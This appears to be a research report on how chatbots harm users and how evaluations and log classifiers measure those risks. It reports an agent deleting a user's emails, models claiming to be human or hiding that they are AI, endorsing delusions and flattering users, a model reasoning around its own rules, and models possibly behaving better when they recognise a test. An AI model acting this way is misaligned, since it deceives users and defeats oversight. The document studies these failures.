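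Google has also tried a chatbot on 98 real patients at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation, a safeguard that patients at home don't have. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

These results suggest that current models could close much of the gap that the Oxford researchers found if they ask the right questions. But none of the newer studies compares the decisions people make with and without a chatbot, so they don't show whether more accurate diagnoses lead people to act on them, for example by going to hospital with chest pain.

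### Advice on personal problems

People seem quite willing to act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, with 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had mostly received suggestions about their hobbies.

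Participants were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% still followed advice that an LLM judge rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them.

Right after the conversation, people who had received advice on a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up there was no difference. About 6–8% of people in each group had developed meaningfully worse symptoms of depression or anxiety.

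However, the control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than talking with a friend or not talking to anyone. It also relied on participants' own reports of whether they followed the advice. The trial provides little evidence about bad advice, because reviewers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter had replaced those before participants saw them. People who follow good advice this readily might also follow bad advice, which would increase disempowerment potential, the risk that an exchange distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

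Some evidence suggests that users are discerning about AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This discernment protects users from advice that sounds wrong, but it protects them less from mistakes that come with a plausible explanation.

Accurate advice can also harm someone if it does not fit their situation. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* points out that people ask chatbots about fraud, stalking and domestic violence, where a good answer has to lead to steps that are safe and feasible for the person asking. For example, changing every password is sensible after a data breach, but if a woman's partner secretly monitors her phone, doing so may alert him that she is planning to leave.

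### Who gets worse answers

The quality of an answer depends partly on how the user writes the question, which can disadvantage people who know little about a subject. The economist Taha Choukhmane and colleagues studied chatbots' financial advice, and MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following it would bring people closer to the saving and spending patterns recommended in standard economic models. But the chatbots told people who had lost a job to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings.

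A typical user asked where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. MIT Sloan explains in a separate article that the models did better with a detailed "academic" prompt that specified things like life expectancy, retirement age and the risk of losing income. Few people without financial training would write such a prompt, so those who most need advice may get the weakest answers, though they may still be better off than with no adviser.

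Users also pass on other people's misjudgements. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took two emergencies from that test and ran 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race, gender and whether someone had played down the symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only seven of the 16 versions for asthma and nine of the 16 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Its recommendations varied most when someone had played down the symptoms. Two conditions are too few to rule out differences by race or gender, but the result suggests that patients whose families dismiss their symptoms may be at particular risk.

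A chatbot can affect users unequally even when they all have equally good access to it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study by Otis and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 to small business owners in Kenya. Its advice improved results for owners whose businesses were already doing well and worsened them for those who were struggling. This is stronger evidence of harm than a difference in test scores because the study measured how the businesses performed.

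Some groups are also more at risk from bad advice because they are more likely to act on it. In the UK trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed the advice more often. Luettgau and colleagues don't know why, but these users may have asked about things that were easier to act on.

### How delegating a task removes practice

People learn many skills by trying something, getting it wrong and working out why. Someone who delegates the task to an AI gets the result without this practice, so a beginner may never acquire the skill and an expert may slowly lose it.

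Shen and Tamkin tested the effect on beginners in a randomised trial of 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant for explanations or the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio's concepts without AI.

The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz, which the paper equates to two grade points, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

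How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who had the AI write everything and pasted in the result finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Another four, who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%, the lowest of any group. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, and they scored 65% in 22 minutes. Two had the AI write the code but then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been keener to learn.

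Not delegating work to AI takes some effort. In an early pilot on another recruitment platform, 35% of the people Shen and Tamkin told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch platforms and check screen recordings to get a valid control group.

The trial does not prove that AI makes users slower or dumber, though the blogger Sean Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people are treating it as proof of both. The AI group was no slower, and the quiz came straight after a short task, so it measured what people picked up that day. It did not measure what they remember months later or whether they lost any skill they already had. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that a newer coding agent that does the whole job from one request might leave the user with even less practice.

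*Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which GPT-4 helped students solve more maths problems. When the students later worked alone, they did worse than students who had never had the help. In another study that the survey cites, students who practised on questions written by AI got higher marks in their final exam. Together, the studies suggest that one remedy is to have AI set questions that students must answer from memory.

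Nobody knows how much skill people across society are losing because of AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains that records of AI use show which tasks people bring to a chatbot, but not whether they could do those tasks alone. Experiments measure that, but only for small groups in particular settings. The paper proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to regular tests without AI, while varying whether the AI provides answers, hints or feedback.

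Some skills may not be worth keeping. Al-Refai and colleagues mention a dyslexic student who wondered how much people still need to learn spelling when AI corrects it automatically. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering code syntax to matter less in future, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a quick query can fix a syntax error. Under the definition of user harm used here, forgetting a skill is a harm only if it leaves the person seriously or lastingly worse off, so forgetting how to spell may not harm the dyslexic student.

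The argument works less well for skills that people need to notice the AI's mistakes. A programmer who can't find errors has to trust whatever code the AI writes, and the ability to find errors suffered most in the trial. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people will need to check its work by hand, so the number of such skills should shrink. But students often do exercises, such as school essays on *Macbeth*, only for the practice, which they lose by delegating the work even to a reliable AI.

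### How private details turn into harm

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves because the details make the answers better. In the UK trial, 77.7% of participants followed the chatbot's advice when it had access to their personal information, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. Those who received personalized advice also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those who received generic advice. The interviewing chatbots in Google's symptom study were more accurate because they got people to share more about their health. Each disclosure may be reasonable, but over 20 friendly questions a user may reveal a whole medical history that they would never write down in one go.

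Users may also paste in a document without considering everything in it. Someone who wants help replying to an angry email from a sister may disclose her address, her diagnosis and the state of her marriage without her consent.

A model can then infer things the user never stated. Suppose someone asks for a low-salt recipe, then for help rearranging night shifts at a named hospital, and a week later for a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay. Together, the requests suggest a health condition, an occupation, an employer and money trouble. In the symptom study, among people who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the chatbot's five best guesses included it about 78% of the time. Those people were describing their symptoms on purpose, so that figure is a rough upper limit on how often a model could infer a diagnosis from passing remarks.

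Memory features make the problem worse by collecting remarks from separate conversations into a profile. Somebody who picks up an unlocked phone may only have to ask the assistant to learn that the phone's owner is pregnant or looking for another job, instead of reading through months of chats. The assistant can also bring up a remembered detail at a bad moment, such as when the user is sharing their screen with colleagues.

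The information can also leave the user's account. Find Psychologist's *Should You Ask an AI Chatbot for Personal Advice?* warns that a conversation with a chatbot is not confidential in the way a session with a psychologist or lawyer may be. Depending on the product, the company may store the conversation, have it reviewed, use it to improve the system or sell it. A thief who obtains stored conversations could use them to blackmail the user or to impersonate the user convincingly to a bank.

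None of this is harm until the person loses something, such as money, a job or their safety. That makes privacy harm unusually hard to count. Someone who falls for a fraudulent call rarely learns how the caller got their doctor's name, and a rejected job applicant may never suspect a leak. Privacy complaints, like those in the Reddit posts described earlier, therefore mostly record the exposure rather than any loss that followed.

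### When an AI agent makes a mistake

An AI agent's mistake can take effect immediately because the model's output is a command to another program, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. An agent that misreads "clear out the old drafts" may delete the final versions. One that books trips may pay for the wrong dates, and one that handles messages may send a private complaint to the person it is about.

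An AI agent has many chances to make a mistake during a long task. If it takes each step correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 steps. Most mistakes are trivial, and a good agent will notice and repair many of them. Mistakes matter most to the user when they can't be undone. For example, a user can quickly rename a badly named folder but may be unable to recover one that the agent permanently deleted.

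*AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Meta's director of AI security let a bot organise her work inbox. The bot deleted many of her emails without warning, and she said she had to hurry home and unplug it.

Sorting email does not require the power to delete it. If the bot had been allowed only to read and label messages, the worst it could have done was mislabel them. If she had wanted it to remove some, the email system could have let it move them to a folder she could restore them from, and required her approval after the first few. Being able to revoke the bot's access from her phone would also have helped.

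Such limits need to be in the email system and not just in the agent's instructions. An agent can misunderstand or ignore an instruction to ask before deleting anything, but it can't delete emails if the system doesn't give it permission to. A person who has to approve 500 deletions will also soon stop reading the requests, so it is safer to restrict what the agent can do and require approval only for the few actions that can't be reversed.

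Kayser-Bril asks whether AI is to blame for such losses, or whether people who blindly trust a chatbot would have done something foolish anyway. He thinks there is a strong case that AI is at least partly making matters worse, but says the question needs more research. The Meta case is some evidence against blaming careless users, since a director of AI security should have been better able than almost anyone to foresee the danger. But it is only one case, and specialists may be more inclined to give an experimental agent access to their real accounts.

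## Testing models with scripted and simulated users

Developers and outside researchers can look for many of these failures before a model reaches the public by sending it messages like those users send and grading its replies. No real user takes part, so these tests can measure risk factors but not harm. But they are cheap and repeatable, and they let testers explore situations, such as a suicidal crisis, that would be unethical to stage with real people.

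### How a test is built

Testers first define a behaviour narrowly enough that two graders would usually agree on whether a reply shows it. They then have the model respond to a single fixed message, continue a stored conversation, or talk with a simulated user that reacts to each reply. Experts or an LLM judge grade the replies against written criteria, and the testers combine the grades into a score.

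Suppose testers want to know whether a chatbot draws lonely users away from other people. The chatbot fails if it presents itself as a replacement for someone in the user's life, or encourages the user to avoid that person when there is no sign of danger. Without the condition about danger, the chatbot would fail for telling a user to stay away from a violent ex-husband.

The testers then instruct a language model to play Ruth, a 67-year-old widow whose sister phones every evening. Ruth writes short messages and first mentions the calls in her third. In her sixth, she says the chatbot is easier to talk to than her sister and asks whether she should stop picking up. The conversation lasts eight turns, and the testers run it five times because a chatbot's replies vary.

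In one run, the chatbot answers the sixth message by promising Ruth that it will always be there and will never make her feel guilty. The LLM judge reads the conversation so far and marks a failure because the promise presents the chatbot as a substitute for her sister. In another run, the chatbot says the calls sound tiring and suggests asking her sister to ring twice a week instead. The judge passes this reply because it would keep Ruth in touch with her sister.

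If two of the five runs contain one bad reply each, the chatbot has failed in 40% of conversations but 5% of its 40 replies. A score therefore means little unless the testers state whether they counted conversations or replies. Five runs are also far too few to give a reliable estimate. With two failures in five, the true share of failed conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%, which is why real tests use hundreds of prompts or conversations.

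### A design code for sociable chatbots

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began *EUDAIMONIA* by writing a code of conduct for chatbots. In two listening sessions, they asked more than 30 practising and academic psychologists which patterns of interaction made them most worried about users' well-being. Trust-and-safety staff at several AI companies then described failures they had seen in deployment and helped refine the requirements. Lawyers involved in court cases over young users' suicides also contributed.

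The code has three principles. A chatbot should be open about not being human, so it should not fake hesitations, say "we" as if it were a person, or stay silent about being an AI when a user treats it as a real person. It should protect relationships between people, so it should not invent a life story, claim emotions, flatter users, go along with their mistaken claims, or offer itself as a replacement for human company. Finally, it should not use hooks to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

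Many of the banned behaviours, such as sharing personal details and returning affection, make people like each other. Some, such as saying "we", look trivial on their own, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that a single violation harms anyone.

To test the code, they searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for opening messages that had drawn a violation. They kept 322 and had language models rewrite other messages to produce 647 more. They then gave every message to three older models. Whenever one of them broke a requirement, that requirement became a check for that message, which produced 3,147 checks in total. A violation rate of 20% therefore means that a model failed a fifth of these checks, each of which at least one older model had already failed. Its rate in ordinary chats is probably much lower.

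Huang and colleagues released results for 22 models in May 2026 and later added four from September, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate in the first group, at 27.2%. Grok 4.7 has since reached 13.8%, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed around 60%. Grok 4.7 still broke at least one requirement on 32.2% of messages.

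The 26 models failed most often by not disclosing that they were AI and by offering themselves as replacements for human relationships, each in 63% of the relevant checks. Flattery followed at 54%. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer made almost no difference, so these failures probably reflect how developers train models to behave more than how well the models can reason.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

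*DelusionEval* tests models partway through real conversations that had already gone badly. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals. The model under test receives the conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checks the reply for some of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The test discards that reply, and for the next item the model again receives the original log, including the original chatbot's replies.

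The original chatbots showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86.2% of the replies that the judge checked for them. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. Comparing these figures with the original 86.2% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked those stretches of conversation for containing the behaviour. When they reran the same stretches with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it showed the behaviours in 50.3%. The still large fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of OpenAI's improvement. Part of the gap between GPT-4o's two figures may also come from memory features and hidden instructions in the live product, which the test leaves out. If so, the test understates how badly deployed chatbots behave.

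The models behaved worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Newer and larger models did not do better on every behaviour. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviours such as romantic affection in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

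A chatbot can get around its own rules through its written reasoning. One Qwen model's reasoning included a statement that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, followed by the conclusion that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Users who don't know they are talking to an AI may trust its advice too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether models admit to being AI. The researchers surveyed 503 people in the UK, 62.6% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. They then showed 784 people from 49 countries scenarios such as a customer service chat or a dating conversation, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were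 talking to an AI.

This produced 3,152 written and spoken replies in five languages. Only 31% were direct questions. Other people asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or told it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe.

The main test used only the direct questions, because failing to disclose in reply to those falls below a minimum standard of openness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies and counted only clear statements of being an AI as disclosure. Disclosure rates among 17 text models ranged from 8% to 92%, with the highest rate for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.1. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. In text, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation and the choice of model 18%, so a test with only a few phrasings could give a very inaccurate picture of a model.

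A company that builds a product on a model gives it instructions that the user never sees. Among the best performers, a single line telling the model never to say it was an AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, found that all eight flagship models tested would hide their identity when instructed to, and that seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it. A model's good result in a neutral setting is therefore weak evidence of how a product will behave when its maker wants it to pass as a person.

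### Simulated patients

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, introduced a test called SIM-VAIL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, and the aims included getting a false belief confirmed and getting help with a risky action. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and stopped early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

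Two Claude models graded the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. On the broadest, "concerning behaviour", Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. The chatbots gave their worst replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania and their least bad replies to those with OCD. Scores worsened as conversations went on. The chatbots gave less concerning replies to psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims, so what users asked for doesn't fully explain the scores. Risk was highest when a reply that would normally be supportive reinforced the user's particular problem, as when a chatbot keeps reassuring someone who can't stop seeking reassurance.

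A Claude model came first in a test that Claude models ran and graded, so its lead might have reflected favouritism. The researchers therefore retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They concluded that favouritism did not explain the lead. This is probably right, but they compared the 1.9 with GPT-5's score from the original audit. Retesting the other chatbots in the same way would have been a stricter check.

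### The case against static tests

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that most safety tests miss harms that build up through interaction. They give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard test, but the system could gradually change how the student makes decisions and whom they depend on.

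Researchers find three faults in standard tests. First, the tests grade single replies. Second, they assume all users are alike, although people use models differently and models adapt to whoever is writing. Third, they may not measure what they are named for. For example, a test for manipulation may count manipulative sentences without showing that they change anyone's decision.

The proposed remedy starts with scenarios that reflect why and how people use a system, since delegating a task differs from idle conversation. Researchers should then measure how the model's behaviour changes people's beliefs, feelings and actions. Finally, they should choose a form of human participation that suits the question. They can use chat logs to study natural behaviour, controlled studies to establish causes, and simulated users where exposing real people would be unethical. Once experiments have tied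 a behaviour to an effect on people, testers can screen for that behaviour with a cheap static test.

Newer tests partly address this. SIM-VAIL varies the user and runs for several turns, and DelusionEval's results with longer histories support the complaint about single replies. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on later turns of 229 conversations. The models ranked broadly as they had on opening messages, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth to 14th. Single messages are therefore useful for rough screening but can give a misleading result for a particular model. The complaint about measuring effects still stands, because none of these tests measures change in a person, and even a very long conversation is not the same as months of use.

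### How far LLM judges agree with clinicians

Automated grading makes large tests feasible. Gausen and colleagues graded more than 1.7 million replies, more than any panel of clinicians could. The strongest evidence that clinicians would give similar grades comes from VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on matters such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the LLM judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

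| Test | What the judge decides | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| RealityTest | Whether a reply admits to being an AI | 0.895 (kappa) |
| VERA-MH | How safely a chatbot handles suicide risk, on five dimensions | 0.81 (alpha) |
| DelusionEval | Whether a message shows a given behaviour | 0.566 (kappa) |
| SIM-VAIL | How concerning a reply is, from 1 to 10 | 0.49 (correlation) |

These statistics are not strictly comparable, but judges seem to do best when the question is simple or the criteria are detailed. In SIM-VAIL, two clinicians' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41, so the judge met a low standard by agreeing with a clinician at least as well as another clinician did. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study had trained on a shared 30-item form, which helps people agree but does not prove the form is right. All six worked for Spring Health, as does Bentley.

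The judging method behind DelusionEval matched human graders' verdicts 77.9% of the time, so its percentages are approximate, but its ranking of the models may still be correct. The ranking barely changed when Huang and colleagues replaced their Claude judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes favouritism by the judge unlikely, although different language models could make the same mistakes.

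### Whether the tests resemble real use

Clinicians disagree about how realistic simulated users are. The 27 clinicians who checked SIM-VAIL rated the realism of its simulated users 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% of exchanges clearly artificial. In Bentley's study, ratings were mixed, both for realism and for how well the conversations conveyed the intended level of suicide risk. If a simulated user openly states suicidal thoughts it was supposed to hide, the test is too easy for the chatbot.

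A high realism rating may also mean only that the text matches the reader's idea of a distressed person. In EUDAIMONIA, seven annotators saw pairs containing a real message and an AI rewrite, and tried to pick the real one. When the rewrite had passed a naturalness check, they were right only 29% of the time and usually chose the rewrite. Machine-written text is also less varied, as Gausen and colleagues found when they compared people's questions about AI identity with generated ones. Ibrahim and colleagues add that simulations can reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes.

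Real chat logs avoid these problems, but the user's messages are fixed. In DelusionEval, the user's next message always responds to the original chatbot, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the person. SIM-VAIL's simulated users do react to the model being tested, but they are instructed to provoke failures. This helps find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter them.

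A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a real user. The SIM-VAIL researchers found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but a chatbot could recognise it without saying so. Moore and colleagues worry that their own software left clues by replacing people's names with fictional full names, sometimes with professional titles that look odd in a casual chat.

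Developers might also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or not. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, makes this harder by generating new conversations for each model from a fixed set of patient profiles. Huang and colleagues keep their longer conversations private, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra took the top two places on the private conversations as well, which is good evidence that they had not simply learned the public questions.

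### What a good score means

Scores go out of date quickly. The *Nature Medicine* audit appeared in August 2026, but all nine of its chatbots dated from 2025 or earlier. It ranked Grok 4 worst, and a month later Grok 4.7 had the best score on EUDAIMONIA. The two tests measure different things, but a reader who relied on the audit would have known little about the Grok then on sale. Newer versions are not always safer. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose that it was an AI 16.3 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7. Testers therefore need to repeat their tests with every release. Shared methods would make the results easier to compare, which is one reason AISI and its foreign counterparts are working on common practice.

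A good score is evidence that one version of a model, under stated settings, seldom showed the tested behaviours on the testers' inputs. It doesn't show that the model does well on related behaviours. For example, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. A good score also doesn't show that users are unharmed, and Moore and colleagues warn against treating a strong result on their test as evidence of clinical safety.

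In the invented test, a chatbot could pass every run by telling Ruth to keep answering her sister's calls. A real widow might agree with the same advice and still not answer, because the chatbot is available at any hour. Classifiers that monitor live conversations could count how often such exchanges happen, but only a study that follows users could show whether they lose touch with their families.

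## Estimating how often risky conversations happen

The evidence of how many chatbot users are in crisis is in companies' logs, since tests only measure how a chatbot responds to a crisis. These logs are far too large for people to read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. Companies therefore search the logs with software and use the results to estimate how common signs of risk are.

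### How the search works

The company first writes down what counts as a sign of risk, such as a user describing a plan for suicide. A program that needs little computing power discards the many conversations that are clearly unrelated, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet. A stronger language model compares the rest with the written definition. People then label a sample by hand to find out how often the software is wrong.

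The result is an estimate of prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given sign in a stated period. Its reliability depends on the software's errors. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain the sign. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of conversations containing the sign that the software flags. Specificity is the share of conversations without the sign that the software does not flag.

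Suppose that 10 conversations in 1,000 mention a suicide plan, and that the software flags 12 conversations, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 67% (8 of 12), its recall is 80% (8 of 10) and its specificity is 99.6% (986 of 990). Lowering the software's threshold for flagging usually raises recall and lowers precision. A company that responds to a flag by showing a helpline number can tolerate more false alarms than one that alerts the user's parents.

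### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or attachment in a given week. The table lists these estimates, and its last column applies them to one billion weekly users, a number ChatGPT had passed by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

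| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called all of these initial estimates that might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

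The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a single message is enough to count a user. The gap between the two hints at how concentrated the signs are. If the average user sent 28 messages a week (an invented figure), 100,000 users would send 280 messages with signs of psychosis or mania. Those messages would come from 70 users, who would send about four each.

A weekly figure also doesn't determine how many people show signs of psychosis or mania over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6%, if different people do each week. The true share must be in between, because some episodes last for months and others for days.

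OpenAI has since released figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT, but these don't measure distress. Teens use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A suicidal teenager could easily use it only briefly.

Outside researchers have shown how much such estimates depend on the definition. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. They found that 0.21% of conversations involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, touched on mental health in any way. A novelist asking about a character's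 depression could count under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When a sign is rare, a detector with even a tiny false positive rate can flag more users wrongly than correctly. Suppose 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It correctly flags 560 of the 700 users with signs, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 999 people. Only 36% of its 1,559 flags are correct. A company that simply counted the flags would report a prevalence of 0.16%, more than double the true figure.

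Tests on artificial data can understate how often a filter's flags would be wrong when crises are rare. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily, where most of them work, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the rest. With the same error rates, 72% of its flags would be correct if 2% of messages described a crisis, but only about 8% would be correct if 0.07% did.

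OpenAI's general moderation filter would be more precise, with about 90% of its flags correct at 2% prevalence, but it caught only 41.9% of the crisis messages. The Verily filter's specificity fell to 85.9% on a second dataset, which would reduce its precision at 2% prevalence to about 12%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that such filters should screen messages for human reviewers and not act alone.

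### Correcting the estimate

A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, this gives (0.00156 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.07%, which is the correct rate.

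However, a small error in the assumed specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. If the company believed its detector's specificity was 99.85% instead of 99.9%, the same flags would give a prevalence of 0.007%, a tenth of the true figure. If it believed the specificity was 99.95%, it would get 0.13%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 15,000 harmless users' conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a weak detector.

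The WildChat study shows how the correction can fail. McBain and colleagues tested their classifier on 370 human-labelled conversations and found 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At that specificity, the classifier would wrongly flag about 5% of unrelated conversations, but it flagged only 4.90% of all conversations, so the formula gives a prevalence slightly below zero. The published error rates also imply that the classifier flagged about 14% of the 370 conversations, so the validation probably used a different cut-off from the broad count. The validation's error rates therefore can't be used to correct either headline figure.

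A company can estimate the share of users at risk without relying on specificity by multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers can check a few hundred flags, but recall is much harder. In the example, the 140 missed users are among about 998,000 unflagged ones, or one in 7,100, so reviewers who checked a thousand unflagged users at random would probably find none. They could sample more heavily from users who fell just short of being flagged and weight the results to compensate, but they would still find few of the missed users whom the detector had rated completely harmless.

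Recall can be very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that an LLM judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, and it warns against mixing units. For instance, a company can't use recall measured on single messages to correct the share of users flagged, because a user who sends 20 worrying messages gives the detector 20 chances to flag that user.

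### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has looked for a wider range of problems than mental health emergencies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of disempowerment potential:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking them.
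- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when the user hands over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict without thinking it through.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when the user hands over decisions that depend on their values. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written word for word, with instructions to wait three or four hours first.

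Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from none to severe. It rated reality distortion potential as severe in about one of every 1,300 conversations. Anthropic estimates the severe rates at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Moderate cases were much more common, particularly in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Since software development made up about 40% of use, a company whose customers mostly wanted relationship advice could have a far higher overall rate with the same model.

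The rates for severe cases are approximate. In validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counted as matching a "severe" one. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. The severe level of reality distortion includes supplying fabricated information as well as confirming delusions, although fabrication was rare.

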